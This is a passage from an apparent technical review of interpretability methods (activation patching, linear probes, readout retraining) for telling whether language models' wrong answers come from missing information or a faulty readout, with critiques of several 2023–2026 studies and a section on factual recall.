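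The early layers clearly matter, but both hybrids fell outside the range of the two original models, so stitching itself also has an effect. The hybrids stayed close to the originals when judging statements about various facts, a task on which fine-tuning had made little difference. However, the models did well on that task, and a small disturbance can more easily reorder the answers when performance is near chance. Laubrock didn't test a comparable near-chance task on which the versions agreed.

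Patching by position gave a clearer result. After layer 16, exchanging the states of the text itself changed almost nothing in Apertus. Exchanging the states after the text, where the question appears in the prompt, raised the fine-tuned model from −0.04 to 0.41 and lowered the base model from 0.43 to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

In the lower layers, the representation of the text contributed to the decline in one of the two models. Replacing the Apertus base model's text states with the fine-tuned version's at layers 2 to 12 reproduced 22% to 46% of the decline, while the same exchange in OLMo 2 reproduced none of it at any layer.

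### Changing the training data

Differences in the fine-tuning data might explain why post-training helps with negation and hurts with authorship. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. However, a search for set phrases can miss requests, and other examples may also have taught the models to handle negation.

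Laubrock tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with 1,994 judgments of who had written a German news text. The table gives the d′ of the resulting models' answers.

| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels added | Random labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| News texts held out from training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
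| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of news and textbook texts but made its judgments of chat messages worse than chance. Probes fitted to the base model's text states worked almost as well on those of the fine-tuned models, and vice versa, so the training had mainly changed how the model used information it already contained.

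If the model had learned to use clues that identify AI-written news, its answers on the chat messages should follow those clues even where they are misleading. Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the base model and applied it to the 300 chat messages. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with the answers of those trained on random labels.

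This is strong evidence that training can change which decodable information a model uses. It doesn't explain the decline after the original post-training, because fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce it.

### Input positions and output positions

Laubrock's patches often worked best at the positions after the text. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) also compared positions. They had models answer yes-or-no questions about grammar, stereotypes, logical coherence, world knowledge and what a character in a story believes. They then used linear probes to look for the right judgment at the positions of the text being evaluated and at the positions of the model's output.

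Across models, tasks and prompt styles, probe accuracy at the input positions barely correlated with answer accuracy. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.15 at the input positions and 0.62 at the output positions.

The contrast probably overstates the case for unused information. The output positions appear to include the model's own "yes" or "no", so a probe there can partly detect the answer the model has just given. In line with this, the output probes agreed most with the model's behaviour in the early layers, where a hidden state still mostly reflects the token at its position. Input information was also related to individual answers. When Waldis and colleagues compared probes and behaviour item by item, the correlations across the five tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 for the input positions and from 0.22 to 0.70 for the output positions.

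Waldis and colleagues then tested cause and effect by blocking attention from all later positions to the instruction. The models' accuracy fell by 58.0 points, but the probes' accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the input positions and 3.0 at the output positions. The researchers conclude that instructions mainly govern how a model expresses what it has encoded.

But accuracy had been only about 66% before the block, so it must have dropped to roughly 8%. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would score 50%, so the models must mostly have stopped giving either answer, as expected if they couldn't access the instruction to do so. The drop shows that the models need the instruction to give the right kind of answer, but not that they had computed the correct answer and failed to output it.

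The more useful test blocked the instruction only from the text under evaluation, and accuracy fell by just 4.0 points. In these tasks, the models could evidently process the text almost as well without information from the instruction.

### When a patch at one position fails

A patch can fail even when the information is present and the model uses it. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts with five worked examples of a task, such as putting a word in capitals, followed by a new input. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy from the state at the last token of the examples. The researchers then replaced that state with the average state from another task, at each of the 28 layers in turn, but the model never switched to the other task.

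Setting the state to zero at layer 14 had no effect either, and the model still got every answer right. The other examples also showed which task to do, so the model didn't need that state.

Replacing the states at many positions worked much better for some tasks. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the layer 8 states at all the example answers, the model switched from repeating a word to capitalising it in 94% of cases. Replacing the states at the inputs as well raised this to 96%. In a separate test of how many positions were needed, replacing one to three had no effect, and replacing ten worked in 10% of cases.

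The 96% comes from a single pair of tasks, though. The average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%, and 40 of them were below 10%. The states seem to carry the form of the answer more than the task itself. Nothing transferred when the other task was also to write the word in capitals, but with a full stop after it.

The zeros also don't rule out a single state that could switch the task. Cheng and Zhang tested the end of the last example and the start of the new input, but not the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer.

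### The same change, three recovery rates

Han and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to interpret a failed patch. They changed names or number formats in 677 maths problems and tested three models. For each model, they took 60 problems it had solved only in the original wording and patched the positions where the prompts diverged, one layer at a time.

| Model | Solved originally but not after rewording | Fixed by patching | Fixed by zeroing one feed-forward block |
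|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | 46 of 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | 21 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 (0%) | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues call Llama's failures localized, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled. Mistral and Qwen differ in which kind of block fixed more errors when zeroed. For Mistral it was the attention blocks, which fixed 27 of 60 errors, and for Qwen it was the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes each position separately.

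The problem with this interpretation is that a recovery rate of 0% suggests the patches missed part of the difference between the two prompts. If a first-layer patch covered every position where they differ, it would almost turn the reworded problem back into the original, which the model had solved. Some of the 60 problems should then have recovered, however widely Qwen distributes its information. For example, "$5" and "5 dollars" can take up different numbers of tokens, which shifts every later word to a new position. Models divide text into tokens differently, so this could explain some of the gap between them.

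The successes with zeroing also need caution. Han and colleagues counted a problem as fixed if zeroing worked in at least one layer, and each model has about 30. With so many attempts, a random disturbance may sometimes change a fragile answer back to the right one. To rule this out, they would need to try disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to the rewording.

Even a high recovery rate doesn't mean the failures are easy to repair. Patching gives the model saved states for the same problem it is trying to solve, and a general repair has to work without them. For Llama, adding the average difference between the original and reworded states fixed only 12.2% of the failures, compared with 7.2% for Qwen and 5.2% for Mistral. This order roughly fits the three labels, but each label is based on one model.

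### Whether a patch carries the missing information

A successful patch may also restore something less specific than the information under study. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) removed a few attention heads that Qwen2.5 7B needed for adding and subtracting times. Restoring the output of the most important head over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. This repair does not by itself show that the head tells the model which operation to perform.

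Quirke tested this by copying the head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. The log probability of the answer to the addition rose by 1.209. But it rose more, by 1.338, when the copied output came from a problem with the same operation as the one receiving it. The head was therefore carrying general information about the prompt, which the 82% repair couldn't have shown.

The same control would help with a failing run. If a patch from the matching successful run fixes the answer, you can try a patch from a successful run with a different right answer. If that works equally well, the first patch didn't supply the missing information. It may just have restored the answer format or moved the model away from its wrong answer.

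### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Researchers can also replace only one direction within a hidden state. Let a be the state from the first run, b the state from the second, and v a unit vector along the chosen direction. The patched state is

b + (v·a − v·b)v.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2·h2 + h3. The output is always x and comes entirely from h3, because h2 is always zero. Changing h2 would still change the output, whereas changing h1 has no effect.

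Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the difference in h1 between the two inputs makes the patch activate h2, while h3 stays the same. The patched direction therefore seems to be where the network stores x, even though the patch never changed h3.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence about Mary and John in a shop that breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". They tried to make the model answer "John" by patching between prompts that named the two people in a different order. The table shows the percentage by which patching reduced the logit margin in favour of "Mary". A value above 100% means the margin reversed on average.

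| What they replaced | Share of the margin lost | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward block in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction within that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the full hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Both directions came from distributed alignment search. The disconnected part is what the next matrix multiplication removes, so it can't affect the output by itself. Most of the patch's effect depended on that part inside the feed-forward block, but little of it did in the full hidden state. Another warning sign is that replacing the whole block didn't weaken the preference for "Mary", even though replacing one direction within it did.

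The toy network is less conclusive than it looks. Makelov and colleagues point out that if you describe its state along different axes, the supposedly false direction can take the role of the genuine one, and h3 no longer has special status. This objection is weaker for GPT-2, because the new axes would have to mix the feed-forward block with other components of the model. Another possible description of the GPT-2 result is that the block contains two signals that normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them.

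A patch along one direction can correct a wrong answer without showing where the original computation went wrong. Before using such a patch to diagnose an error, researchers should check that replacing the whole component also helps, and that the patch still works after they remove the part of the direction that is disconnected from the model's output.

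## Repairing or retraining the readout

Activation patching changes the hidden states and leaves the rest of the model as it was. In *readout retraining*, researchers instead freeze the hidden states, change only the part of the model that reads them, and check whether the right answers return. If they do, the states probably held the information all along.

In the first toy model, the smallest repair changes only the threshold c. A larger repair also changes the weights w1 and w2, which in a language model means refitting rows of the output head. The smallest repair that works helps indicate what was wrong.

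The test comes from work on image classification, including *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, so it does badly on cows on a beach. You can retrain just its last layer on a small set of pictures in which cows and other animals appear equally often on grass and on sand. If accuracy on the beach cows rises, the network had probably learned what cows look like but was giving too much weight to the grass. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can raise accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, but that the retrained classifier is still susceptible to spurious correlations, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that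 the new layer uses the intended feature.

### A model that always says yes

In the logic study, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, while a probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues also measured the model's own logit margin between YES and NO, which requires no training. The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, so the output scores contained most of the information about validity. But every margin was positive, and on average they were 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer would switch to NO.

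Villuri and colleagues repaired the readout by moving that point. They fitted a new threshold and tested it on held-out proof patterns, as they had done with the probe. The threshold was close to 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Placing the threshold at the median margin also gave 81.0%, and this requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

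No threshold could have done much better. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves with the same spread, the highest possible accuracy is

best accuracy = Φ(z(AUC)/√2),

where z is the conversion used for d′ and Φ reverses it. An AUC of 0.887 gives about 80%. The probe's AUC of 0.964 gives about 90%, and the probe did get 89.8% right. Of the 40 points between the model and the probe, the threshold therefore accounts for about 31. The other 9 reflect a weaker ranking in the output scores.

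Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the new threshold. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the AUC barely changed (0.880 to 0.893). Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve. Writing probably let the model do more computation.

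The right threshold depends on the prompt, so you would have to refit it for each one. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models, giving 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A threshold fitted to one wording gave 77% to 83% accuracy on wordings with a similar bias, but 63% to 75% where the bias differed by two standard deviations.

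An 8-billion-parameter version of the model failed in another way. Its accuracy was 94.3% when it had to choose between YES and NO, but 84.8% when it could write freely, because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither word. Counting those responses as logical errors would be a mistake, whatever the hidden states contain.

### Telling the failures apart

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the AUC of the margin with that of a probe.

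| Failure | Margin's AUC | Probe's AUC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A new threshold |
| Wrong direction | Near 0.5 | High | New weights on the hidden states |
| Nothing to read | Low | Low | No repair of the readout |

A real failure can have more than one cause. The 0.6-billion-parameter model failed mostly because its threshold was wrong, but its output head also separated the two kinds of conclusion only 75% as well as the probe's direction did. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the output head separated them as well as the probe's direction did.

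The table leaves out another failure. When the models had to answer with arbitrary letters ("B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise), the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but it favored the wrong letters. This is the same reversed ranking as in the toy model, and changing the margin's sign would repair it.

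A diagnostic test should also give a null result when there is no information to find, and the maze task, in which an ant moves on a grid, checks this. Every false position is the true endpoint of another route, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is true or false. A probe given only the stated position had an AUC of exactly 0.500, which is chance level.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so neither a new threshold nor new weights would have helped much. On routes of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704, so the hidden states held some information that the output scores lacked. A 1.7-billion-parameter model also said YES to nearly everything on the maze, but its fault was different. Its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a new threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

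The comparison is weaker when the probe reads an earlier layer than the output head does, because information readable at that layer may be lost by the final layer, in which case the head is not at fault. The best layer for the probe was 18 in both tasks. In the logic task, the probe's AUC stayed around 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16 onward, so the information probably survived. On the short maze routes, the AUC peaked at layer 18, so it is unclear whether the information survived.

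### Retraining nine rows of the output head

A wrong direction needs a larger repair. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, tried one on Qwen3-8B, using counting questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. Garcia retrained only the nine rows of the output head for the tokens "1" to "9", each with 4,096 numbers, and then restricted the model's output to those nine tokens.

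| Task | Original model | Nine rows retrained | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things mentioned in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
| Occurrences of a letter | 49.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Items in a list | 57.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Addition | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The gains are large on three of the tasks. The 100% for addition is less impressive, since the original model already got 93.3% right.

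In free generation, where any token can come next, the retrained model's accuracy on passages was 0%. In one set of 2,000 prompts, it never produced a digit within the first eight tokens, while the original model nearly always did and got 25.5% right. Retraining can cause this by pushing the scores for all nine digits below those for a space or a new line. This doesn't affect a choice among digits, which depends only on how the nine scores compare with each other.

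Another experiment separates whether the model writes a digit from which digit it writes. Garcia multiplied the nine original rows by three, which makes their scores larger without changing their directions. The model's accuracy over the whole vocabulary rose from 0% to 26.5%, close to the 26.8% it achieved on those prompts when it could choose only digits. Larger scores got the model to write digits but didn't help it choose the right ones.

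The 0% in free generation came from rows trained only to choose among digits, so it doesn't show that free generation is beyond any repair of the output head. Garcia also trained the nine rows to make the right digit beat the other tokens, and this version ranked the right digit first in the whole vocabulary for 60.3% of prompts. Free generation in these experiments always takes the top-ranked token, so on the same prompts this version should begin about 60% of its answers with the right digit.

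Garcia reached 83.1% in free generation by adapting the attention weights instead. The method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), adds small trainable matrices to existing ones. Here it used 7.67 million parameters, compared with 36,864 for the nine rows, to change which positions the model attends to and what it copies from them. Garcia concludes that the count has to be routed better before it reaches the output head.

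That may be right, but adapting attention changes the hidden states, so the model may have learned to count better, and the experiment no longer tests the readout alone. The result also doesn't point to attention in particular. In a comparison with one random seed, adapting the feed-forward blocks gave 96.0%, while adapting the same attention weights as before gave 63.5%.

The 60.7% on passages also needs a better explanation. Garcia attributes the shortfall mainly to competition from non-digit tokens, but there is no such competition when the model may choose only digits. Elsewhere in the study, a linear classifier trained on final-layer states got 100% of counts right. Nine retrained rows are essentially the same kind of classifier, so the shortfall probably comes from the training method or the choice of prompts. Changing only the training method raised accuracy from 56.7% to 67.5%.

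### What a cosine of 0.032 means

Garcia explains the counting failures geometrically. At every layer, the direction a probe uses to read the count is almost perpendicular to the output head's digit rows, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.032.

Unrelated directions would give much the same result, as with the 88-degree angle in the calendar study. Their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096, so the largest cosine is two standard deviations from zero and the average, 0.016, is one. Garcia acknowledges this and considers it the fault itself, since the output head is no better aligned with the count than a random direction would be. For comparison, a probe for the token the model was about to produce had a cosine of 0.115.

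But a small cosine doesn't predict failure. Qwen3-8B got 88.7% of counting questions right when they were in more natural language, though the cosine was 0.015. When Garcia retrained the digit rows on counting examples, accuracy rose from about 25% to 51.5%, while the cosine rose from 0.007 to 0.028, still below the value that is supposed to explain the failure. Similarly, in the logic study's 4-billion-parameter model, the head's direction had a cosine of only 0.26 with the difference between the average states for valid and invalid conclusions, yet it separated the two kinds of conclusion as well as the best probe direction did.

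Part of the problem is that Garcia compared the probe with each digit row separately. A choice between digits depends on the differences between rows, but the digit rows are similar, with an average cosine of 0.735 between them. The probe's cosine with a single row therefore mostly measures the part that all the rows share, which raises or lowers all nine scores together.

Garcia's own data contain an example from a task about finding the largest number in a passage. Comparing the probe with single digit rows showed no alignment beyond chance, with an average cosine of 0.019. But the probe's cosine with the direction that puts the digits in order was 0.088, more than five standard deviations from zero.

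The position of the probe matters too. Garcia's R² of 0.997 for counting comes from a probe on the average of the hidden states at the words being counted, whereas the output head reads only the last position of the prompt. When Garcia applied the head to the averaged states, it gave the right count at most 23.4% of the time, but this is not evidence of a readout fault because the model never applies its head to those averages. At the last position, the head's accuracy peaked at 41.6% at layer 26 and was 38.6% at the final layer.

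Garcia also found the count at the last position, with an R² of 0.993 at layer 2. The count was less precise by the final layer, where adapting attention raised the probe's R² from 0.974 to 0.998. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 9, the typical error fell from about 0.42 to 0.12. Rounding to the nearest whole number would then be right about 77% of the time before the adaptation and almost always after it. So the original failure was partly in routing, because the count that reached the final state was too rough, and partly in readout, because a classifier could still do much better than the model's head.

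### Swapping output heads across one training step

If a model worked earlier in its training, researchers can restore its old readout instead of training a new one. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) did this in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, using small transformers that learned addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Such models first memorise their training examples and only much later learn to answer new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. In these experiments, accuracy on new examples sometimes collapsed after grokking.

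Janati and colleagues saved the weights just before and just after a single training update in each of five collapses. They paired the hidden states from one moment with the output head from the other. The table gives accuracy on sums the model had not trained on.

| Run | Old states, old head | New states, old head | Old states, new head | New states, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 96.4% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
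| 2 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 89.5% | 91.0% | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 91.3% | 98.7% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

The old head worked at least as well on the new states as on the old ones, while the new head failed on both. This is about the most direct evidence possible for a readout failure, because it required no fitting. The researchers also trained fresh output heads on the collapsed models' hidden states, using 3,830 sums. These heads got between 98.2% and 100% of the other 8,939 sums right.

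The new head failed because the hidden states had acquired an enormous average. Let μ be that average and ΔW the change in the output head. For a hidden state h, the scores change by

ΔW(h − μ) + ΔWμ.

The second term is the same for every question. The average state had a length above 10,000, so even a small ΔW could greatly shift the scores of the 113 possible answers. Adding only this term to the old scores reproduced each collapse to within 0.33 percentage points of accuracy. Adding only the first term left accuracy between 87.2% and 100%. The collapse therefore resembles the wrong threshold in the logic study, but with misplaced scores for 113 answers instead of two.

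Knowing where the damage occurred was not enough to fix its cause. Janati and colleagues tried various repairs on two collapsed models and continued training. Whenever a repair worked and they kept the optimiser's memory of earlier updates, accuracy on the training data fell below 90% again at the next update. They prevented the collapses by calculating the loss more accurately, starting well before the collapses would have occurred. With that change, none of the five runs collapsed in 100,000 steps.

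The same symptom had a different source in a second setting, where the models rescaled their hidden states at several points and used the accurate loss from the start. All four new runs still collapsed. Swapping parts of the model showed that the damage was in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. With the old embeddings and every other part updated, accuracy was at least 98.4%.

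Training new output heads no longer reliably restored these models' accuracy. The new heads reached 2.7%, 17.4%, 64.9% and 93.8% in the four runs, compared with at least 98.1% one update earlier. In the first three runs, much of the information was gone or no longer in linear form. In the fourth, most of it remained, though the model itself got only 62.9% right. Someone who had studied only the first setting might have expected every such collapse to be a readout failure.

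### A retrained head is also a probe

The main objection to retraining the readout is that the new head, like a probe, learns from labelled examples. It may use a by-product of the input, or carry out a step the original model never took. Better answers would then reflect what the new head had learned, and the original model might never have had the answer.

Janati and colleagues have a good reply for their own task. They trained the same kind of head on the same networks at two earlier stages. It got at most 0.23% of new sums right before the networks had any training, and at most 1.12% once they had memorised their training examples but could not yet answer new ones. Guessing would give about 0.9%. A new head evidently can't learn modular addition from just any hidden states, so its success after a collapse must depend on what the network learned between memorising its examples and the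 collapse.

The evidence on counting is weaker. When Garcia retrained the digit rows on school maths problems with one-digit answers, accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 12.8%, so retraining doesn't make every task solvable. But Garcia used only 150 training problems, and counting words in a passage may be much easier to learn using by-products such as word frequencies.

The repaired rows also failed to carry over between prompt styles. Rows trained on natural-language questions scored 18.0% on the artificial passages, slightly below the 20.7% before retraining. Garcia suggests that the model stores counts along different directions in different formats. But the result would be the same if the rows had learned a new shortcut for each format.

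### When retraining helps too little and too much

A looped language model passes its hidden states through the same block of layers several times, and some of these models rescale the states between passes. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with this rescaling, damaged them by removing it, and then refitted the output head and the final rescaling step just before the head.

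The two tasks were evaluating logical circuits and following a pointer to its target. The median accuracies below were measured after four passes, the number used in training.

| Task | Intact model | Rescaling removed | Output head refitted | Last layer refitted too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 99.8% | 63.9% | 75.6% | 94.0% |
| Pointers | 100.0% | 77.5% | 84.5% | About 100% |

Refitting the output head recovered about a third of the loss. Ten times as much training raised the recovered share on circuits only from 33% to 35%, which suggests that a new output head could not repair most of the damage.

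Refitting the head can improve accuracy without undoing the fault under study. With a single pass, removing the rescaling between passes changes nothing, because there is nothing to rescale. Refitting the head still raised accuracy on circuits from 57.8% to 67.1%. That gain of 9.3 points is not far below the 11.7 points gained after four passes, where there was damage to repair. The single-pass gain doesn't prove that the head learned the task, because these models had trained with four passes and the original head may have been a poor match for one.

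When Viakhirev and colleagues also retrained the last layer of the repeated block, they eventually recovered the whole loss on circuits. They conclude that the damage lies in that layer and the output head. The experiment can't establish this, because the model uses the layer on every pass, so retraining it changes the hidden states from the first pass onward. A valid readout test must leave the states it reads unchanged. The layer also holds 4.2 million of the model's 19 million parameters, which gives it ample capacity to relearn the task.

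The researchers also removed the rescaling from Ouro-2.6B, a larger released model. Its accuracy on the circuit questions fell from 64.2% to zero. The two answers are equally common, so always giving the same one would score 50%, and a score of zero means the model had stopped producing either answer. A new linear probe on its hidden states scored only 55.6%, compared with 51.9% for a probe trained on shuffled labels, so the model had lost the answer as well as the format, at least in any form that a linear readout could recover.

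### Does a linear probe have an unfair advantage?

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, answer the objection by arguing that their probe has no more capacity than the model's output head, so anything the probe finds is available to the head. They tested whether video language models can count repeated actions, such as push-ups, in clips with 1 to 20 repetitions. Their probe was a linear classifier on the final-layer state at the last position of the prompt, trained on 1,000 labelled clips. The output head is also a linear map, and it reads the same state after a rescaling step.

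On real videos, Qwen3-VL-8B's own answers were off by an average of 7.88 repetitions, compared with 3.05 for the probe. For Cosmos-Reason2-8B, the average errors were 3.91 and 2.49. On artificial clips, such as those of a flashing disc, both models' answers were off by almost 8 on average and the probes by about 0.6.

The argument does rule out that the probe succeeds by using a more powerful kind of function, because someone could write its weights into the output head. But equal capacity means only that the two readouts could compute the same functions after suitable training. The probe was trained on 1,000 labeled examples of exactly this task, while the output head had to learn to predict every kind of token in every kind of text. A linear readout trained on labels can still learn something new, such as the sum of two numbers that the model never added.

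The comparison also favours the probe because it learns in training that the counts run evenly from 1 to 20. Always guessing 10 on such clips would give an average error of 5, which is better than Qwen's own answers. Some of the probe's advantage could therefore come from learning the range, but not all of it, at least for Cosmos. After Khoshnoodi and Bargal removed the effect of clip length, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the true counts, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers.

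The head also can't give a two-digit answer in one step. These models write 14 as "1" followed by "4", and they produce the second digit from a later hidden state. So Khoshnoodi and Bargal also compared the scores for the words "one" to "twenty", which are each a single token. Each model still favoured a single word whatever the true count, "fifteen" for Qwen and "eighteen" for Cosmos, so the second digit doesn't explain the failure.

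A probe on Cosmos's first block had an average error of 2.91 on the real videos, not much above the 2.49 at the final layer. Most of the information the probe used was available almost as soon as the model began processing the clip. This is more consistent with the probe relying on a by-product of the input than on a count the model built up over many layers.

The artificial clips give the clearest reason for doubt. Each lasted four seconds, and both models received about 16 frames of it, too few to show 20 separate flashes. Yet for clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, both probes came within one of the true count more than 91% of the time. They can't have been reading a tally of repetitions that the model had seen. More likely, each count produced its own pattern of frames, and the probes learned from the labels which number went with which pattern. The model had no such labels, so its wrong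 answers on these clips are poor evidence of a readout failure.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal also showed the models real clips with eight frames per repetition, and the answers still got worse as the counts rose. Testing the probe on those clips would be a fairer comparison, since the model could see every repetition.

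## Failures in factual recall and reasoning

Probing, erasure, patching and readout retraining all require access to a model's hidden states. Companies that sell closed models rarely give outsiders that access, so outsiders have to work from the models' answers alone. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses only these answers to try to separate facts a model never stored in its weights from facts it stored but can't recall when asked.

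### Stored facts and known facts

The test uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two entities, such as Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where the band played its first gig. A direct question asks for the entity that comes later in the source text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and a reverse question asks for the earlier one ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

The model answers each question eight times, and another language model marks the answers. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

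g = c / (c + i).

Answers that are too vague to mark don't count. The two central definitions use these grades:

- A model has *stored* a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. One task asks the model to continue the passage, and the other replaces the last sentence with a direct question.
- A model *knows* a fact if g is above 0.5 on all of four questions asked without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, each in a different wording.

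The models had to do the storage tasks without "thinking", meaning without writing out reasoning before answering, because reasoning could let them derive a fact they hadn't stored. They answered the other questions both with and without thinking.

Calderon and colleagues collected more than four million answers from 13 Google and OpenAI models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The frontier models at the time had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking (the paper's results section gives 26% to 34%), but only 11% to 12% with thinking. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but didn't directly know.

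Models failed on rare facts mainly because they could not recall what they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the rare ones. Recall also fell when questions were reversed, from 82.9% of stored facts to 74% for GPT-5. In a multiple-choice format, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on reversed questions, which shows that they could recognise answers they had failed to produce.

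Storage was a much bigger problem in small models. Gemma 3 1B neither stored nor otherwise knew 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

### Is the passage a test of storage or a strong cue?

The passages have a median length of 100 words, so they give the model a lot of help. A capable language model may be able to guess a venue from a passage about a Manchester band without having stored the fact. Tulving and Pearlstone's category names raised the same problem.

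Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language model select only answers that a reader couldn't guess from the passage. The selection seems to have worked fairly well, since the smallest Gemma model fails on 85% of the facts and so evidently can't guess many of the answers. A stronger model might still guess more of them. Testing a model on passages about events after its training data ended would measure this guessing directly, because the model can't have stored those facts.

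A bigger concern is that one definition is stricter than the other. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, and the questions are independent. It would count as having stored 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts, but as knowing only 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. This 33-point gap would look like a recall problem even though the passage made no difference. Real answers about the same fact aren't independent, so the example exaggerates the effect. GPT-5 also missed 17% of its stored facts on direct questions alone, so some of the gap remains under a milder requirement. Still, the headline figures probably overstate the gap between what the models have stored and what they can recall.

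Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored. Thinking recovered only 5% to 20% of the unknown facts that the models hadn't stored, and it made their answers more consistent, so they weren't just benefiting from more varied attempts. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison between stored and unstored facts is flawed. A model may have missed only one of the four questions about a stored fact, but it probably missed all four about a fact it never stored. Thinking may therefore have had fewer answers to correct for the stored facts.

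Even a perfect test of whether a model's weights store a fact couldn't establish a readout failure, because a stored fact may still be absent from the hidden states that a particular question produces.

### Answers the model recognises but never gives

Researchers look for such traces in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models in the studies below have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest has 72 billion. They are much weaker than the best current systems, so their mistakes show how an error can arise but are little evidence of what AI can do today.

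Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then compared several ways of scoring the candidates. For each one, they calculated

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer).

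Three of the scores used only the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth was a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and a candidate answer. The probe ranked the answers best for every model and question type. Its average K was 40% higher than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

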